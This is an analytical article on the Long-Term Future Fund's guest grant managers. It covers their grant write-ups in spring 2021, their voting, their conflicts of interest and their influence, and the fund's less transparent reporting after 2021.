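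Hubinger is the only guest known to have become a regular manager. He co-wrote the fund's July 2021 report, but Bergal and colleagues described only Rodriguez as a guest, so Hubinger had probably been promoted by then. He had left by the time Bergal looked back on the fund in 2023. She did not include Eth among the permanent managers who had joined under her, and Eth was not an author of the reports on grants from mid-2021 to April 2023, so he probably left after his first term and came back as a guest. Eth's status after March 2024 is unknown.

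Some other people may have been guests. Matthew Graves co-wrote the report on grants from January 2022 to April 2023, and Eli Lifland co-wrote the one on grants from May 2023 to March 2024, but neither author list gives their role. Taking part in the fund's public question session in September 2023 doesn't show whether someone was a guest. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* states that most of the fund's grantmakers, including both regular managers and guests, had agreed to answer questions (Zhang, 2023).

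### The spring 2021 round

The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report is the best evidence of what guests did. It covers 27 grants worth $1,650,795 and lists who wrote up each one. Eth, Gooen and Hubinger wrote up 12 of the grants, worth $610,729, or 37 percent of the money.

| Guest | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth | Legal Priorities Project | Legal research and operations staff | $135,000 |
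| Eth | Tegan McCaslin | Research on AI forecasting and strategy | $80,401 |
| Eth | Sam Chorlton | Analysis of genetic material from environmental samples | $37,500 |
| Gooen | Po-Shen Loh | An app to fight pandemics | $100,000 |
| Gooen | Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | General support | $60,000 |
| Gooen | Joel Becker | Doctoral research on forecasting and pandemics | $42,000 |
| Gooen | Naomi Nederlof | A summer research programme for students in Switzerland | $34,064 |
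| Hubinger | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Research engineers | $48,000 |
| Hubinger | John Wentworth | Research on how AI systems represent the world | $35,000 |
| Hubinger | Anonymous | AI safety research | $33,000 |
| Hubinger | David Reber | Research on a cautious AI agent | $3,273 |
| Hubinger | Marc-Everin Carauleanu | A paper on evolution and AI alignment | $2,491 |

A signed write-up shows who argued for a grant in public, but not who decided to make it. The guests' grants were also somewhat smaller, with a median of about $40,000, compared with $65,000 for the grants that the three regular managers wrote up. Adam Gleave wrote up the two largest, of $250,000 and $200,000. The fund may have kept the biggest decisions for its regular managers, or Gleave may have known more about those two applications, both for academic work on AI safety.

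Eth's largest grant went to the Legal Priorities Project, a new organisation that wanted to produce longtermist legal scholarship and use it to influence policymakers. He had some doubts about the plan because he thought principled academic arguments were rarely the reason policies were adopted, even when politicians cited them. But he had skimmed the whole research agenda and read parts of it closely, and was impressed. He expected policymakers to take the team seriously because of its academic credentials, and thought that backing a new organisation in a new area would show whether the approach was worth pursuing. Because he was a researcher, he trusted his judgment less on the operations hire and partly deferred to the project.

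Hubinger had more specialised knowledge of the work he assessed. Wentworth was testing the "natural abstraction hypothesis", the idea that the concepts people use are natural features of the world, so trained AI systems will tend to learn similar ones. If so, there is some chance that a system would end up with the right goals more or less by default. Hubinger found the research very exciting, though he didn't expect it to change his estimate of that chance much. He would have supported Wentworth anyway, because he thought researchers who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure" and be free to follow their own ideas. He also cited the enthusiasm of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, his colleagues at MIRI.

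Gooen was initially sceptical of Loh's app, NOVID, which was meant to warn people when an infection was still several steps away in their network of contacts. Several researchers whose judgment the fund trusted were mildly or highly positive about it. Gooen used the app for about three weeks in Berkeley and saw no cases, probably because he stayed at home a lot and it had few users nearby. He thought it could teach people how to handle future pandemics, but that other funders were a better fit. Those funders would have taken months to decide, so the LTFF paid $100,000 as an advance. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a separate grantmaker, later awarded NOVID more than $100,000, the LTFF would receive the amount above $100,000, up to a maximum of $100,000. An award of $150,000, for example, would return $50,000 to the LTFF.

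EA Funds had hoped that guests would widen the range of views and knowledge on the team. Six of the guests' 12 grants were not mainly about AI, and all six came from Eth and Gooen. Eth brought more time, and perhaps more interest, to applications outside AI, but he didn't always have expertise in their subjects. He acknowledged in his write-up on Chorlton's company that he had no background in biosecurity, and he relied on the opinion of a well-regarded person in the field and a talk by the biologist Kevin Esvelt.

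### Whether guests' votes counted

The scores for Wentworth's grant are the clearest evidence that guests took part in decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund disclosed that four of its six managers gave the application the maximum score, one gave it a lower score and one did not score it. Only three of the six were regular managers, so at least two guests scored the application, and at least one of them gave it the maximum.

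Their scores probably didn't change the result. If the fund used its usual scale from −5 to +5, four top scores and the lowest possible fifth score would have averaged 3. Without one of the top scores, the average would still have been 2.5, and the fifth manager is very unlikely to have given a −5. The report gives no breakdown of scores for any other grant, so readers can't check whether guests decided a closer case.

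Hubinger continued to support Wentworth after his guest term. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report on grants from the second half of 2021, he was the evaluator for another $50,000 to Wentworth, which a private funder paid on the fund's recommendation. Habryka also supported $45,000 for someone to work as Wentworth's apprentice. By then several managers clearly admired Wentworth, so this support can't be attributed to Hubinger alone.

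### Conflicts of interest

In early 2019, committee members abstained from scoring applications where they had a conflict of interest, but they could apparently still be quite close to the people they funded. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 for Anand Srinivasan's AI safety research and disclosed that the two had founded a software company together. Zhu wrote the case for the grant and did not say whether he had abstained from scoring it.

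EA Funds' 2021 draft policy allowed managers who had withdrawn from a vote to keep advising the others. The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report mentions only that they stayed out of the vote and the final discussion, so they may have taken part in earlier discussions.

Guest managers recused themselves from three grants in that round. Hubinger recused himself from a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi, a researcher he was working with and mentoring for about an hour a week. Gleave, who wrote up the grant, usually set a high bar for long-term independent researchers, but gave Hubinger's mentoring as one reason to be more positive about Shimi. Hubinger's mentoring therefore helped the application even though he had no vote on it.

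Eth and Gooen both stayed out of the decisions on $70,000 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and $80,000 for David Manheim's project on risks from AI. The managers didn't explain the conflict over Rethink Priorities. Manheim had written in his application that Eth was co-leading his project, though the Future of Humanity Institute already paid Eth's salary. Gooen's reason for staying out of the decision on Manheim's project is unknown.

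Regular managers' conflicts of interest gave guests a majority of the votes on two other grants. Gleave was doing his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, so he did not vote on the center's $48,000 grant for research engineers, which left guests as three of the five voters. Hubinger, who wrote the case for that grant, reported that Gleave had told the fund early on that he found the engineers' work quite helpful. Gleave and Habryka stayed out of the decision on $5,280 for Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk, which left three guests and Bergal to vote. The guests could have outvoted Bergal, but she favoured the grant, so there is no sign that they did.

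Some guests were also earlier grantees of the fund or had ties to them. Gooen received $70,000 from the LTFF in 2019 to build infrastructure for forecasting. In his write-up on the Stanford initiative, he disclosed that he had used the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the charity handling that grant, to help pay contractors for his forecasting site. Langosco's supervisor at Cambridge was David Krueger, whose new research group received $200,000 from the fund in spring 2021. It isn't known whether any of that money supported Langosco. Former grantees and their students often know the field well, but choosing guests from this group does little to address Rebecca Kagan's complaint that the fund recruited from too narrow a pool.

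Later reports have less information about conflicts of interest. Hubinger, by then a regular manager, evaluated a further $17,355 grant to Shimi in the second half of 2021, and the Long-Term Future Fund's report did not mention a recusal. He may no longer have been mentoring Shimi, or the fund may have stopped publishing recusal notes; none of the write-ups in that report includes one.

### Influence beyond single grants

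Gooen may have had more effect by suggesting that the fund accept applications all year than through all four of his write-ups. Bergal believed he was the first to propose this, which was her main change as chair. She and her colleagues announced it in their July 2021 report. She guessed that it greatly increased the fund's impact by bringing in good applicants whom other funders could not easily reach.

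She did not say when Gooen made the suggestion. He had applied to the fund by 2019, so he could have made it before he was a guest. By September 2023, at least one respondent in Zhang's question session, who seems to have worked for the fund, thought the fund should return to fixed rounds if it failed to hire more full-time staff within a few months.

Hubinger's promotion is a clearer example of lasting influence. In July 2021, Bergal and colleagues published six write-ups by him, for grants worth about $341,000. In the second half of the year, he evaluated seven grants worth about $717,000. The largest was $305,000 for a summer fellowship that paired people from other fields with AI safety mentors. These grants came after his term as a guest, but EA Funds had intended guest terms as a trial for future managers, and in his case the trial seems to have worked.

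One of the July grants continued a project that Hubinger had supported as a guest. In the spring, he had backed a $3,273 grant for David Reber to build a demonstration of a cautious AI agent that another researcher, Michael Cohen, had helped design. Hubinger had mixed feelings about the demonstration but thought well of Cohen's record. Reber soon stopped working with Cohen, and Hubinger supported a $28,320 grant for James Bernardi to take over. Hubinger referred readers to his earlier reasoning and said he generally preferred to let Cohen choose his own collaborators.

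Guests' opinions also helped the fund raise money. In the August 2023 appeal, Linch quoted Chan, who had just evaluated a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund a third to a half of them. The fund expected to have enough money for a much smaller share. Chan thought the fund could use another $2 million to $3 million. By mid-September it had raised about $1.1 million, or about $3.3 million including matching money from Open Philanthropy, but it is unknown how much of that was due to Chan.

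### A thinner record after spring 2021

Rodriguez was the last guest known to have signed a write-up. In the July 2021 report, she supported $3,600 for Adin Richards, an undergraduate, to study how people could keep growing food after a nuclear war. Richards's application cited Rodriguez's research on the collapse of civilisation. Rodriguez wasn't sure the project would produce anything especially helpful, but she had spoken to Richards, received good references and thought he showed promise as a researcher. The report covered 18 grants totalling $982,469, so her visible share of the spending was less than half a percent.

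Bergal and colleagues also announced in that report that grantees could now choose whether to have a public write-up. The fund's next report, on the second half of 2021, did not appear until 18 August 2022, according to its forum post. The managers had made more grants and had less time, so many entries were only a line long. Two grantees asked to be left out. All four authors were regular managers by then. They mentioned no guests, which could mean there were none or that nobody thought to name them.

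A reader asked why the Long-Term Future Fund had taken more than eight months to publish. Parikh replied that writing reports took time away from making grants. He also thought there was less need for transparency because much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, though he expected people to disagree. He preferred explaining the managers' reasons for grants to just listing them. A list without reasons is also much less useful for tracing guests' influence.

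More grants then went unreported. From January 2022 to April 2023 the fund recommended about $13 million, according to a reply in Zhang's question session, and 52 grantees who received $1.41 million in total asked that their grants not be reported publicly. In the report on the following 11 months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues left out 13 grantees who had received a total of $529,819 and withheld the names of another 25 who had received $790,251.

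Guests could also have had the most influence on each application during this period, because one manager now usually evaluated it alone before the chair checked it. In spring 2021, by contrast, five managers had scored Wentworth's application. In September 2023 Zhang hoped the new guests would help the fund reply to applicants faster, so they were presumably doing a good part of this work. A guest may often have been the only person to look closely at an application.

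All five guests from August 2023 co-wrote the report on grants up to March 2024, but none of them signed a highlighted write-up. According to the report, Zhang wrote all of these, and the main investigator of each grant then reviewed his text. He identified himself as the main investigator of one, a $17,000 grant for biosecurity research, but did not name most of the other investigators.

One of those grants was $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, which runs websites and other services for people in AI safety. The main investigator strongly supported it, but two other managers who had looked at it in detail doubted that it was good enough, and it passed in a vote. According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund generally leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, because it expected a few big successes to matter most. Zhang did not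 say who the investigator was. If it was a guest, this would be the best example of a guest getting a disputed grant approved.
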